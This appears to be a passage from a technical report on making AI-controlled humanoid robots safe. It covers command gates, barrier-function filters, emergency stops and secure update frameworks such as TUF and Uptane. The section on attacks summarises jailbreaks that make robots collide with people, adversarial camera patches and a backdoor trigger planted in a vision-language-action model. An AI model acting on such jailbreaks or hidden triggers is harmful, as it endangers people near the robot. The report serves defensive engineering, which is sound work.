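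The robot should issue the leases itself. If the cloud and the site server could both issue them, a network break between them might leave two parties with valid leases. Leases can also lock people out, just as an attacker could lock the operator out of a Vision 60 robot dog. Stopping the robot should therefore not require a lease, and someone standing beside it should always be able to cancel a lease.

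A remote operator sees the room slightly late and needs a few tenths of a second to react, so the robot should lower its speed limit as the measured delay rises. During handover, it should stand still until the operator confirms control. The operator can overrule the planner but not the command gate, since a person working from a delayed picture can misjudge a distance as easily as a model can. The operator's login should work only for the robot being controlled, a limit that DJI's servers failed to enforce for its vacuums.

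Sometimes the AI directs a person. In one of Google's tests, a human replaced the movement model and controlled the robot remotely, working with the planner. Such an operator needs a clear right to refuse a step the planner gives.

### Local or central control

Running the models on the robot keeps it working when the network fails and lets camera images stay in the building, but it doesn't make the robot secure. The UniPwn flaws were in the robots, and every robot with the same software shared them. A company that receives no data from its robots may also fail to notice that ten of them started behaving strangely on the same day.

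Central computing allows larger models. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a B100 could run a hypothetical 81-billion-parameter movement model almost 10 times a second, while Thor could run a 17-billion-parameter one only twice a second. Central control also makes it easier to keep up with new releases. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, followed in November by a movement model that Parada described as more capable in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). An operator could switch a whole fleet to a new model in one step, but a bad model would reach every robot just as fast.

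A site server keeps images in the building and avoids the delay of the wider internet, but a single break-in can put every robot there at risk. An intruder on a server like that of Adamopoulos and colleagues could send movement commands to 64 robots. Even an intruder who controlled only one program on the server might slow down all the others. When Pohland and colleagues ran a mapping program alongside π0.5 on one GPU without limits, π0.5's delay rose by 230%. Restricting the mapping program to 10% of the GPU reduced that increase to 3% but made mapping much slower.

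For a hospital with one robot, an onboard movement model with a cloud planner looks like the better choice, since there is no fleet to share the cost of an on-site server. A factory with 60 robots has more reason to install such a server. It should give each robot its own credentials, keep the keys for signing updates off the server, and leave balance, the command gate and the emergency stop on each robot. An intruder on the server could still request any movement that the gates allow. Each gate checks only its own robot, so the gates might all approve short, slow walks that together block a fire exit. Preventing that requires a monitor that tracks the whole fleet and doesn't run on the same server.

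## Checking commands before they reach the motors

The command gate doesn't have to work out why the AI model chose a movement, only what would happen if the motors carried it out. In every control cycle it goes through the same steps:

1. Read the proposed command and the latest measurements, such as joint angles, speeds, forces and distances to nearby people.
2. Reject the command if it is too old, badly formed or from a sender without permission.
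3. Predict where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, after carrying out the command.
4. Compare the prediction with the limits on position, speed, force and distance.
5. Pass the command if the prediction is within the limits. Otherwise, find the closest command that is, and send that instead. If there is no such command, replace it with a fallback, such as a controlled stop.
6. Record what came in and what went out.

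For an arm with seven joints, a command may be a list of seven speeds. The gate looks for the closest permitted list, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the requested list. If every limit is a linear inequality, this is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that a computer can often solve in about a millisecond.

### A simple controller in reserve

A gate needs a fallback, and the Simplex design from the 1990s provides one in the form of a second controller that is simple enough to trust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the design's three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a high-assurance controller that only keeps it safe and stable, and a decision module that switches between them. The module returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe again.

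*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller can perform only one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The hospital robot's backup might only be able to slow the robot down, bring its feet together and make it crouch. It doesn't need to be able to fetch a box. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating "capability" from "authority". The AI model has most of the ability, but it keeps control only while the monitor's checks justify it.

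The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because the backup can recover only from some situations. Suppose the crouching controller can save the robot from a lean of up to 5 degrees. At the growth rate calculated for a humanoid in the previous section, a lean grows from 3 to 5 degrees in about 0.15 seconds. The module has to switch before the lean reaches 5 degrees, but if it switches at 1 degree, it will keep interrupting normal walking.

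Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce these interruptions on mobile robots. They give the robot several backup controllers and work out during operation which situations each can handle. The robot stayed safe both when they injected faults and when a controller trained by copying demonstrations ran it. They note that filters that alter commands can cause a different problem, chattering, in which the robot jerks back and forth between corrections.

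In the original design, engineers certify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this advance certification. The system keeps a recently checked safe path in memory and follows it if the next check fails. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. Checking during operation allows more capable backups, but the checks must be correct and fast enough in every cycle.

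A robot can combine the two approaches. The gate makes a small change to a command when that is enough, and the backup controller takes over when it isn't.

### A worked example with braking distance

A *control barrier function* measures how much safety margin the robot has left. Its value is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The gate allows only commands that keep the value at or above zero.

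Suppose the hospital robot is walking towards a person who is standing still. The distance between them is *d*, the closing speed is *v*, the robot can brake at up to *a*, and it must never come closer than *D*. Stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so the margin is

*h* = *d* − *D* − *v*²/(2*a*).

Let *u* be the acceleration towards the person, which is negative when the robot brakes. The distance changes at a rate of −*v*, and the braking distance changes at a rate of *vu*/*a*. The margin therefore changes at a rate of

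*h*′ = −*v* − *vu*/*a*.

The gate requires that the margin never shrink faster than *k* times its current size, so *h*′ ≥ −*kh*. Putting in the expression for *h*′ and solving for *u* gives the rule

*u* ≤ −*a* + *akh*/*v*.

In this example, the distance is 1.2 metres, the minimum is 0.3 metres, the speed is 1.5 m/s, maximum braking is 3 m/s² and *k* is 2 per second. The braking distance is 0.375 metres, so *h* is 0.525 metres. The limit on *u* is −3 + 2.1 = −0.9 m/s², so the robot must already brake at 0.9 m/s² or more. If the AI model outputs a command to speed up, the gate sends −0.9 m/s² instead. It passes a command to brake at 1.5 m/s² unchanged.

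As *h* approaches zero, the limit approaches −*a*, which is full braking. The rule never requires harder braking than that while *h* is positive, so the robot always has a permitted command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that if *h* can't decrease at the edge of the safe region, a system that starts inside stays inside. The paper uses the same braking-distance term to keep a car in its lane.

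The constant *k* sets how early the gate makes the robot brake. With *k* = 1, the robot in the example would have to brake at 1.95 m/s². With *k* = 4, it could still speed up at 1.2 m/s² and would have to brake harder later.

The braking term is essential. Ames and colleagues' first simulation of a car following another required only a time gap of 1.8 seconds and put no limit on the force at the wheels. The car kept its gap, but it accelerated and braked harder than is comfortable for passengers. A robot with the same kind of rule might need more braking than its motors can deliver.

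### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the gate uses the true distance and speed, that the robot brakes as well as expected, and that commands take effect at once.

Suppose the robot in the example is at the very edge, moving at 1.5 metres per second, 0.675 metres from the person. If it brakes fully now, it stops 0.3 metres away. If it brakes 0.2 seconds late, it travels another 0.3 metres first and stops just as it touches the person. Weaker braking also reduces the margin. On a wet floor that limits braking to 2 m/s², the robot would stop 11 centimetres away even without a delay.

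The gate can correct for a known delay. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a slower one, with 1.2 seconds between a command and its effect. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance and braking limits. When the filter predicted the car's state 1.2 seconds ahead, using the commands already on their way, the car stayed within both. But when the filter was set for a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car came too close again. Adding an extra margin near the limits fixed this, so the gate should probably use a pessimistic estimate of the delay instead of the average.

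False measurements do similar damage. If the sensor reports 1.2 metres and the person is 0.9 metres away, the gate requires braking of only 0.9 m/s² when 2.1 m/s² is needed. If the error persists, the robot can creep forward until it touches the person. An attacker could cause such errors with false laser signals. Feng and colleagues point out that false GPS signals can corrupt a robot's position. If the gate never detects a person, it has no distance to put in the formula.

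Even small errors in a safety filter's estimate of an obstacle's position can reduce its benefit. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which the filter kept 92% of its benefit when the estimate was shifted by 25 millimetres, and 73% when it was shifted by 50 millimetres. When the obstacle itself moved 50 millimetres and the filter did not update its estimate, only 28% of the benefit remained.

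If the person is also walking towards the robot, the gap keeps shrinking after the robot has stopped. The gate can prevent the robot from walking into someone, but it can't prevent a collision if the person keeps walking.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A gate that finds no permitted command needs a safe way to stop, and so does a nurse who presses the emergency stop. A stop is *safety-rated* if engineers have shown that it fails dangerously less often than a stated limit, a subject for the later section on certificates. Machine designers distinguish three stop categories:

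| Stop | What happens | Effect on a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The motors lose power at once | The legs give way |
| Category 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | It can crouch or sit first, if the controller works |
| Category 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | It stands still but must keep balancing |

Many motor drives have a function called *safe torque off*, which blocks the drive's output so that no software command can produce torque. This is usually the right response for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold its joints in place. A humanoid would fall without torque, and locking its joints would not help much, because a robot that freezes mid-step can still topple.

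If the 68-kilogram body in NVIDIA's reference design has its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, a fall to the floor releases about 600 joules, as much as a 30-kilogram box dropped from two metres. Folding knees would absorb some of this energy. Whoever presses a stop button on the robot's body may be in the most danger, because they are within reach of the fall. A second button on the wall or on a handheld device would let staff stop the robot from a safe distance.

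Crouching first is safer but needs a working controller. One compromise is a separate safety processor that gives the controller, say, two seconds to crouch and then cuts the power regardless. A hijacked controller could walk the robot three metres in that time at 1.5 metres per second, so the processor should also measure speed and cut the power early if the robot isn't slowing down. The robot might then fall, but that is probably better than leaving an intruder in control. The integrator has to make that choice before delivery, because nobody has time to make it during an emergency.

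### Filters on vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several teams have put barrier-function filters between a vision-language-action model and a robot arm. The first was AEGIS. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built, where the arm has to carry out instructions such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" with an obstacle near the object or in the arm's path. The later filters appear in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and work by Agarwal.

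All four used the π0.5 model without retraining it for the filter. Each pair of percentages in the table shows the model alone first, then the model with the filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Obstacles | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed | Time the filter takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9%, then 31.1% | 57.8%, then 67.5% | 0.36 ms, without perception |
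| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76%, then 27% | 69%, then 69% | 49 ms, with perception |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9%, then 8.8% | 49.1%, then 55.5% | About 8.5 ms, including the safety map |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6%, then 27.3% | 62.9%, then 61.4% | 2.2 ms, without tracking |

The collision rates are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues, like Agarwal, count a collision when an obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre, while Wilkinson and colleagues leave out contacts in which the visible shapes never touch. The scenes were also designed to provoke collisions, so the high rates without a filter do not show how often π0.5 would hit things in an ordinary kitchen.

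A hospital would care most about how often the robot completes a task without a collision. With the filter, it did so in 50% of attempts in Agarwal, 52% in Wilkinson et al. and 56% in Park et al. Those rates are roughly two to three times those of the model alone, but the robot still collided or failed to finish the task in about half of attempts.

Filtering can help a robot finish its task. Without a filter, the arm sometimes knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the object the robot needs. But filtering can also push the arm into positions that were not in the model's training data, where the model may behave erratically. On one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the model kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

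Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own rules. It had three times as many collisions as their filter but completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. The share of tasks completed without a collision was nearly the same for both. Either might be acceptable for a robot working among glasses on a table, but the filter with fewer collisions is clearly better for a robot working among patients, even if it completes fewer tasks.

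### Why collisions remained

One reason is that some filters protect only part of the arm. The filters from Hu, Park and their colleagues cover only the hand, so the forearm or elbow can still hit something. Agarwal's filter adds the wrist and forearm, which reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31% to 25% in a direct comparison. The filter from Wilkinson and colleagues covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. When they left out the held object, avoidance fell from 91% to 77%. The hospital robot's gate would therefore need data on the size of the box the robot is carrying.

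Perception errors cause most of the other failures the teams describe. Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to misidentified or mislocated obstacles and to discarded depth measurements that made obstacles seem smaller. In Agarwal's tests, perfect knowledge of the obstacle's shape and movement would have reduced collisions only from 22% to 18% in the condition with the longest one-way movement, so better cameras alone would not prevent a substantial share of them.

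The filters also differ in what they do when they find no safe command. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm. Agarwal's filter logs the problem and carries out the model's original command, which may be acceptable in an experiment but defeats the purpose of a command gate. Such cases are a normal part of the mathematics. Kiss and colleagues show that a robot may be able to satisfy each of two limits separately, such as keeping its distance and not braking too hard, but not both together.

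There is much less evidence from real robots. Agarwal's small arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues' larger arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but this was a demonstration and gives no failure rate.

The moving obstacles in Agarwal's simulation travelled at 5 centimetres per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second is nearly 30 times as fast. Wilkinson and colleagues update their map 40 times a second, so that person would move 3.5 centimetres between updates. They acknowledge that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors or the arm. All of these arms had a fixed base. A humanoid's filter also has to keep the robot upright while it avoids people, and a command that avoids a collision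 may make the robot fall.

### Attacks on the AI models

Bad commands can come from attackers as well as from accidental mistakes. Perlo and colleagues report that robots inherit weaknesses from the language models they are built on. A *jailbreak*, an instruction worded so that a model ignores its safety training, could make a robot deliberately collide with a person. Perlo and colleagues also warn that attackers could craft a scene or an instruction that passes a check on words or images alone but leads to dangerous movements.

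Published attacks on AI-controlled robots have high success rates. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems that used language models for planning, including a Unitree Go2 robot dog, and often succeeded in 100% of attempts. Vision-language-action models are also vulnerable. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view and reduced success on some simulated tasks by up to 100%. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) hid a trigger in a model during training. The model worked almost normally until the trigger appeared, and the attack then succeeded nearly every time.

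Most of these attacks targeted models without an independent gate, so the rates measure how easily the models fail, not how often a protected robot would hurt someone. A gate that measures distance with its own sensors would enforce the same limits whether or not the model had been hijacked. The main advantage of keeping the gate separate is that its limits hold even if nobody detects the attack.

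The advantage shrinks if the gate depends on the same cameras or the same model. Hu and colleagues and Agarwal use a vision-language model to decide which object the arm should avoid, and a misleading scene might cause errors in both that model and the one controlling the arm. Park and colleagues go further and use attention inside π0.5 to identify the target. Their filter assumes the robot is meant to touch the object receiving the most attention, and protects everything else. This works well when the model is not under attack, and reading its attention takes less than a millisecond. But an attacker who steered the model towards a fragile object might also cause the filter to stop protecting that object. None of the four filter experiments tested such an attack.

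For the hospital robot, the gate should therefore treat people as obstacles whatever commands the model sends. If a task requires touch, such as handing something to a patient, the gate can permit contact only with the hand, at low speed and force.

### The wrong medicine

Suppose the nurse asks for one medicine and the robot brings another. It walks slowly, avoids everyone in the corridor and places the package gently in the patient's hand. Every speed, force and distance is within its limits, so the gate passes every command. Park and colleagues' filter doesn't check the gripper at all, so the command to open the hand passes unchecked.

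Tighter physical limits would not solve this, because the harm comes from what the object is and who receives it, which the gate does not measure. In a similar example from Perlo and colleagues, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The movement may be perfectly smooth, but the glass will slide off and break.

Preventing such mistakes requires a *semantic check*, which evaluates what an action means. Several kinds exist, but their error rates are much higher than engineers expect of an emergency stop.

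One approach is to check the plan before the robot starts. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model that attackers' instructions don't reach. This model turns general safety rules into precise ones for the current surroundings, for example that the robot must not enter a particular room, and a conventional program then makes the plan comply. When the robot was attacked, this reduced the share of unsafe plans it carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. An attacker who can try 100 times might still succeed once or twice.

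Another approach is to give a model written rules and have it judge whether an action is acceptable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. With their best set of rules, the model gave the answer people preferred in 84.3% of cases, so it got roughly one in six wrong. The questions were probably harder than those raised by most hospital deliveries, and newer models may do better, but a hospital would still need to measure the error rate on its own tasks before relying on such a model.

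The filters contain their own semantic checks because they have to identify which object is the obstacle. In Agarwal's tests, the model that names the obstacle chose a plausible but wrong phrase in 6 of 624 attempts (about 1%), and the filter then guarded the wrong object. All six errors involved the same hard-to-recognize object. A hospital robot could therefore make the same error every time it handles one confusing package, and the average error rate would not show this.

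The attention signal that Park and colleagues use may also give early warning of failure. They recorded it in 80 attempts, 36 of which failed. Using only data from early in each attempt, the best version of the signal correctly ranked 93% of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. A robot could use this warning to pause and ask for help. But the signal predicts whether the model will complete the task as it has interpreted it, so it might not reveal an error if the model has confidently misread "10 milligrams" as "100".

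For medicines, the best check may not need AI. The robot can scan the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a short conventional program can compare both with the prescription. Until they match, the gate blocks the command that opens the hand. Engineers can test this program thoroughly because it only compares numbers and doesn't have to interpret meaning. The check doesn't catch a mislabeled package or a mistake in the prescription, and it works only where someone has already defined a correct delivery. The gate also needs an exception that lets a person force the hand open, because a hand that stays closed is dangerous if it has caught a patient's sleeve.

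## Delivering and certifying software updates

An update can replace the controller, the command gate and the limits that the gate enforces, so anyone who can install one can undo most of the protections described so far. Signature checks keep out forged files, but an attacker who controls the hospital's network or the download server can still do a lot of damage using only genuine ones.

### Attacks with genuine files

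Suppose version 7 of the hospital robot's software fixes a hole in its Wi-Fi setup. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker offers the robot version 6, which still has a valid signature. A robot that checks only signatures will reinstall it and bring back the hole. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps the robot on version 6 by replaying the server's old response that no newer version exists.

In a *mix-and-match attack*, the attacker sends the robot genuine files that were never meant to be used together. If the new controller expresses torque in different units from the old motor firmware, the combination could make the robot fall, even though each file works with the matching version of the other. Stealing the signing key is worse than any of these attacks, because the thief can then write software that the robot will accept as genuine.

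*Security*, from the documentation of an open design called The Update Framework (TUF), lists these attacks and several others. For example, a server can send data endlessly until the device's storage is full, or an attacker can raise the version numbers so far that the device treats every later genuine update as old.

TUF divides the power to sign among four *roles*, each with its own keys. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF to vehicles, uses the same four:

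| Role | What it signs | What this helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each software file | Files from strangers, endless downloads |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets lists | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the newest Snapshot | Freeze attacks |
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Continued use of a stolen key |

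Everything a role signs carries a version number and an expiry date. The robot stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower, which blocks rollback. Expiry dates expose a freeze. If each Timestamp file is valid for one day, an attacker can replay yesterday's file only until it expires. The robot can then detect the problem and alert the hospital's staff, though it still doesn't have the update. The robot also needs a trusted clock, because an attacker who sets the clock back can make an expired file look current.

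The Timestamp key is used for signing every day, so it usually sits on an internet-connected server, where it is easier to steal. A thief who has only that key can hide new updates but can't approve any software. The Root and Targets keys are used less often and can stay offline.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls daily signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it protects against a fairly narrow threat. It also means that if the maker's signing server breaks down for a weekend, every robot will report a possible attack. An expired file should therefore stop the robot from installing anything new, but let it continue its normal work, such as fetching boxes.

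Coding errors can also undermine a sound design. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a Go implementation of TUF, which checked for rollbacks incorrectly for every role except Root. A remote attacker could make devices install old, vulnerable software, which TUF is meant to prevent.

### How much a threshold helps

A *threshold* is the number of signatures a role needs. Suppose a maker has three keys, and each has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If any one key is enough to sign and the maker keeps only one, the chance of a forged update is 5%. If the robot requires two signatures out of three, a thief needs at least two keys. The chance of that is

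3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%.

Requiring all three signatures would cut the chance of forgery to about 0.01%, but losing any one key would then block all updates. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the maker would be unable to sign in about 14% of years. Requiring only two of the three lowers this to 0.7% again. The two-of-three rule also lets the maker recover from a theft, because the holders of the two remaining keys can approve a replacement. Under Uptane, a device accepts a change of Root keys only if the change has enough signatures under both the old and new rules.

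These figures assume that the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one server, an intruder who gets into it can take them all, and the chance of forgery is back to 5%. The chance also rises sharply when the keys share only some of their risk. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but there is a 2% chance that a single event, such as the bribery of an administrator with access to all three, exposes every key. The chance of forgery is then about 2.3%, three times the figure for independent keys. Keeping the keys in different buildings doesn't help much if the same person maintains all the computers.

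A signature threshold also doesn't help if the signers all approve a bad file. If the company's build server sends three honest engineers the same infected program, they will produce three valid signatures. Uptane leaves this problem out of its scope, along with malware hidden in a trusted package, and recommends adding other tools to protect the steps before signing. A second signer adds protection against a bad file only if that person checks it separately, for example by rebuilding the program from source and comparing the hashes.

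### One update through Uptane

A car, like a humanoid, contains many small computers from different suppliers, and some are too weak to run all of TUF's checks. Uptane handles this with two servers that must agree. The *image repository* holds every approved software file. People mostly control it, and it rarely changes. The *director repository* is automated and selects the file each vehicle should install. The standard is for ground vehicles but lists medical devices and drones as other possible uses.

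On the hospital robot, the main computer would be what Uptane calls the primary, and each motor drive would be a secondary. An update for the knee drives would go through these steps:

1. The Chinese motor maker writes the new firmware and signs its description. The German integrator has delegated to it the right to sign firmware for that model of drive and nothing else. The firmware goes into the image repository.
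2. Each drive signs an inventory report with the hash of its current software, the latest time it can verify, any attack it has detected, and a number that it has never used before. The main computer collects the reports, signs the whole set and sends it to the director.
3. The director compares the reports with its database of the robot's parts and rejects any that someone has replayed. It works out which versions are compatible, then signs an order that names the file for each drive by serial number. If there is nothing to install, the signed answer has to name this particular robot, so an attacker can't reuse an answer meant for another one.
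4. The main computer does a *full verification*. It checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates from both repositories. It also checks that the two descriptions of the file match in name, length and hash.
5. The main computer downloads the file, checks its hash and passes it to the drive. A drive with enough computing power repeats the full verification. A weaker one does a *partial verification*, in which it checks only the director's order and the file's hash.
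6. The drive installs the firmware when the conditions are right, then signs a new report. It also reports if a check or the installation failed.

An intruder who takes over the director can't get new software past the main computer, because the image repository has no matching description. The intruder could still choose among genuine files, so Uptane recommends that both repositories sign a release counter and a list of compatible hardware to prevent the intruder from ordering an old version or the firmware for a different part. An intruder who takes over only the image repository can add a malicious file, but the director won't order any robot to install it. These protections fail if an intruder controls both repositories.

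Uptane allows partial verification as a minimum for secondaries, but it is weaker than full verification. A drive that checks only the director's order will accept malicious firmware from an attacker who has the director's key and controls the main computer. A humanoid's leg drives are among the parts that can do the most harm, so the integrator should choose drives that can do full verification, even if they cost more.

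### SUIT for very small devices

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has been working on SUIT, a software update format for devices with very little memory. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft as it stood in June. The central part of the format is a *manifest*, a small signed file that contains instructions as well as a description of the software. The instructions come from a short list that includes copying data, comparing a hash, checking that the device is the right model, and running code.

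A motor drive would check the manifest's signature and whether the manifest applies to it, then fetch the firmware, install it and verify the result. It can use the same manifest at each startup, which combines the update with secure boot. A sequence number guards against rollback. The format also has a term for interdependent parts that must change together, which would suit a robot's two knees.

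Uptane specifies the servers and what each may decide. SUIT mainly specifies what the device receives, so the manifest can travel through untrusted servers. Moran and colleagues write that an attacker who breaks into such a server should be able to do nothing worse than block the update. But if an attacker steals the author's key, there is no director with a separate key to stop the forged update, unless the device requires another signature. The draft allows several signatures from parties with different powers. A robot could use both, with Uptane choosing the versions and SUIT manifests carrying the instructions to the smallest drives.

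### Installing on a machine that has to balance

A humanoid has to be in a *safe state* before it restarts for an update because, unlike a phone, it could hurt someone. For the hospital robot, this means sitting in its dock with its hands empty and its motors off. It also needs enough charge to finish the installation and, if that fails, to restore the old software.

To make restoring possible, developers usually keep two copies of the software on the robot, often called A and B. While the robot works from copy A, it writes the new version over copy B and checks the hash. At night it docks and starts from B on a trial basis. A health check then confirms that every sensor responds, that the drives report the expected firmware and that the controller meets its one-millisecond deadline while the robot makes a few slow movements. If the check passes, the robot marks B as good. If the check fails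 or the new software freezes, a simple timer restarts the robot from A.

Letting a robot return from a new software version, B, to the previous one, A, conflicts with rollback protection. If the robot rejects older versions as soon as it installs B, it can't return to A when B fails, but if it always accepts A, an attacker can reinstall A and restore the vulnerability that B fixed. A reasonable compromise is to allow A only until B has passed its health check. If a fault appears weeks later, the integrator can re-release the old software with the security fix and a higher version number.

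Cheap motor drives often lack the memory for two copies of their firmware and have to overwrite the only one. Uptane recommends saving the old firmware elsewhere first, such as on the main computer. Some chips handle part of the recovery themselves. Microchip's *Recovery on Auto Update Programming Failure* describes one that retries a failed update once and then reinstalls the older version. If the chip remains blank, it gives no signal, and a person has to intervene. If each of a robot's 30 drives has a 0.1% chance of failing to update, about 3% of robots will end up with mixed firmware, or 30 in a fleet of 1,000. The controller must prevent the robot from standing up until the versions match.

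Failed updates already leave some vehicles unable to start. Volvo's *No Start Condition After Over The Air Programing* (2026), a notice to truck mechanics, explains that the truck blocks its starter when a wireless update begins. If the update fails badly, the block stays on until someone releases it with a service tool. Polestar's *PS No Start After Failed OTA Installation* (2025) describes cars that won't start because one computer is still in update mode. Staying disabled is safe for a parked truck, though expensive. It would also be safe for a docked robot, but not for one supporting a patient, which is another reason to check the robot's surroundings before installing an update.

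### Releasing in stages

No health check finds every fault, so makers often send an update to a small group of robots first and wait before sending it to the rest. If a fault affects one robot in 200, a first group of 50 has only a 22% chance of including an affected robot. A group of about 600 would raise that chance to 95%. Many humanoid makers have fleets too small for this, so they have to rely more on testing before release.

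Waiting between groups also leaves robots exposed when the update fixes a security hole, since attackers can compare the new and old versions to find the flaw. For a flaw like UniPwn, which could let an attack spread between robots over Bluetooth, a few hours between groups might be better than the week that would suit an update to how the robots walk.

If the director alone controls the schedule, an intruder who takes it over can skip the stages and send a bad order to every robot at once. To limit the damage, each robot could wait a random period of up to two days before installing any update without an urgent label. A different key, kept offline, would have to sign that label. The integrator would then have some time to notice the first failures and withdraw the update.

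### When only the model changes

The behaviour of a vision-language-action model depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. An update can replace all of them without changing any code. The same signatures and hashes protect the weights file, but the usual tests for faulty software would find little, because the program still starts, meets its deadlines and produces numbers in the right format, even though the robot may have become slightly worse at keeping a cup upright. Xu and colleagues found that even a change meant only to make a model faster can alter its behaviour.

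Finding small changes in behaviour takes many attempts. Suppose the old model completes 95% of deliveries and the new one 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the integrator would need about 2,200 attempts with each model. That is practical in simulation but slow on real robots. An easier additional check is to run the new model alongside the old one for a few days without connecting it to the motors. The integrator can then compare the two models' commands and examine the cases where they differ. This doesn't show what would have happened once the new model moved the robot differently, so it can't replace tests in which the model controls the robot.

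The weights also have to match the rest of the software. A new model may require a different camera position or list the joints in a different order, which would be a mix-and-match fault even if no attacker caused it. The signed description of the model should name the versions of the controller and command gate that the integrator tested with it. The command gate and its limits should be signed with different keys from the model, so that a routine model update can't loosen the limits.

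None of this applies automatically to a model that runs in the American company's data centre. The hospital's contract could require a fixed version and notice of changes. The server could include the version number in each answer, but the robot would have no way to verify it.

### What UN Regulation 156 certifies

Governments already certify how carmakers update vehicles after sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers cars, buses, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive software updates. It doesn't cover robots, but it is the most developed example of what a government can check.

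Under the original text from the UN (2021), approval has two parts. An authority first assesses the maker's *software update management system*, the procedures it uses to prepare and deliver updates. A maker that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority then tests a sample vehicle of each type to confirm that the maker has put the documented measures into practice.

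The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the rules for certifying software updates are very different from conventional vehicle rules because they rely on audits and interviews. In the Netherlands, the national authority or a technical service it designates does the audit, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

Auditors look for procedures that identify every software version and its hash, find the vehicles that need an update, confirm compatibility and protect the update from tampering. The maker must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it and whether it passed the maker's tests. An auditor can trace a past update from the decision to the vehicles. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state, and must have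 enough power to do so.

The maker decides whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and only updates that do must go back to the authority. Auditors don't have to read the code of every update or approve each one before release. Under the regulation, makers must "reasonably prevent" tampering, but they don't need a minimum number of keys or separate servers, so a maker with one well-guarded key could pass. Owners must be able to learn about an update beforehand, but the regulation gives them no right to refuse it. Vehicle types already approved keep their approval if the maker's certificate expires.

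The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and it counts a change of settings as an update, so it seems to cover new model weights in a car. But it only requires the maker's testing to be "appropriate", and doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable drop in performance. A robot maker could document an update thoroughly even if the update made its robots clumsier.

ISO 24089 is a voluntary standard on the same subject. ISO (2023) describes requirements for the whole organisation and for individual projects, covering vehicles, their computers, the supporting servers and the update packages. BSI adds that the standard gives makers, suppliers and other partners a common understanding of their responsibilities. That would be useful for the hospital robot, where a fault could lie with the motor maker, the integrator or the AI company. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025)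 records a proposal to map the regulation's requirements to the standard, to help people apply the rules. Following ISO 24089 can help a maker prepare for the audit, but it doesn't replace the authority's approval.

The rules are still changing. The UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) reports that a set of amendments became binding on 4 June on all countries that apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* discusses the question of when manufacturers must give an approved system its own software identification number.

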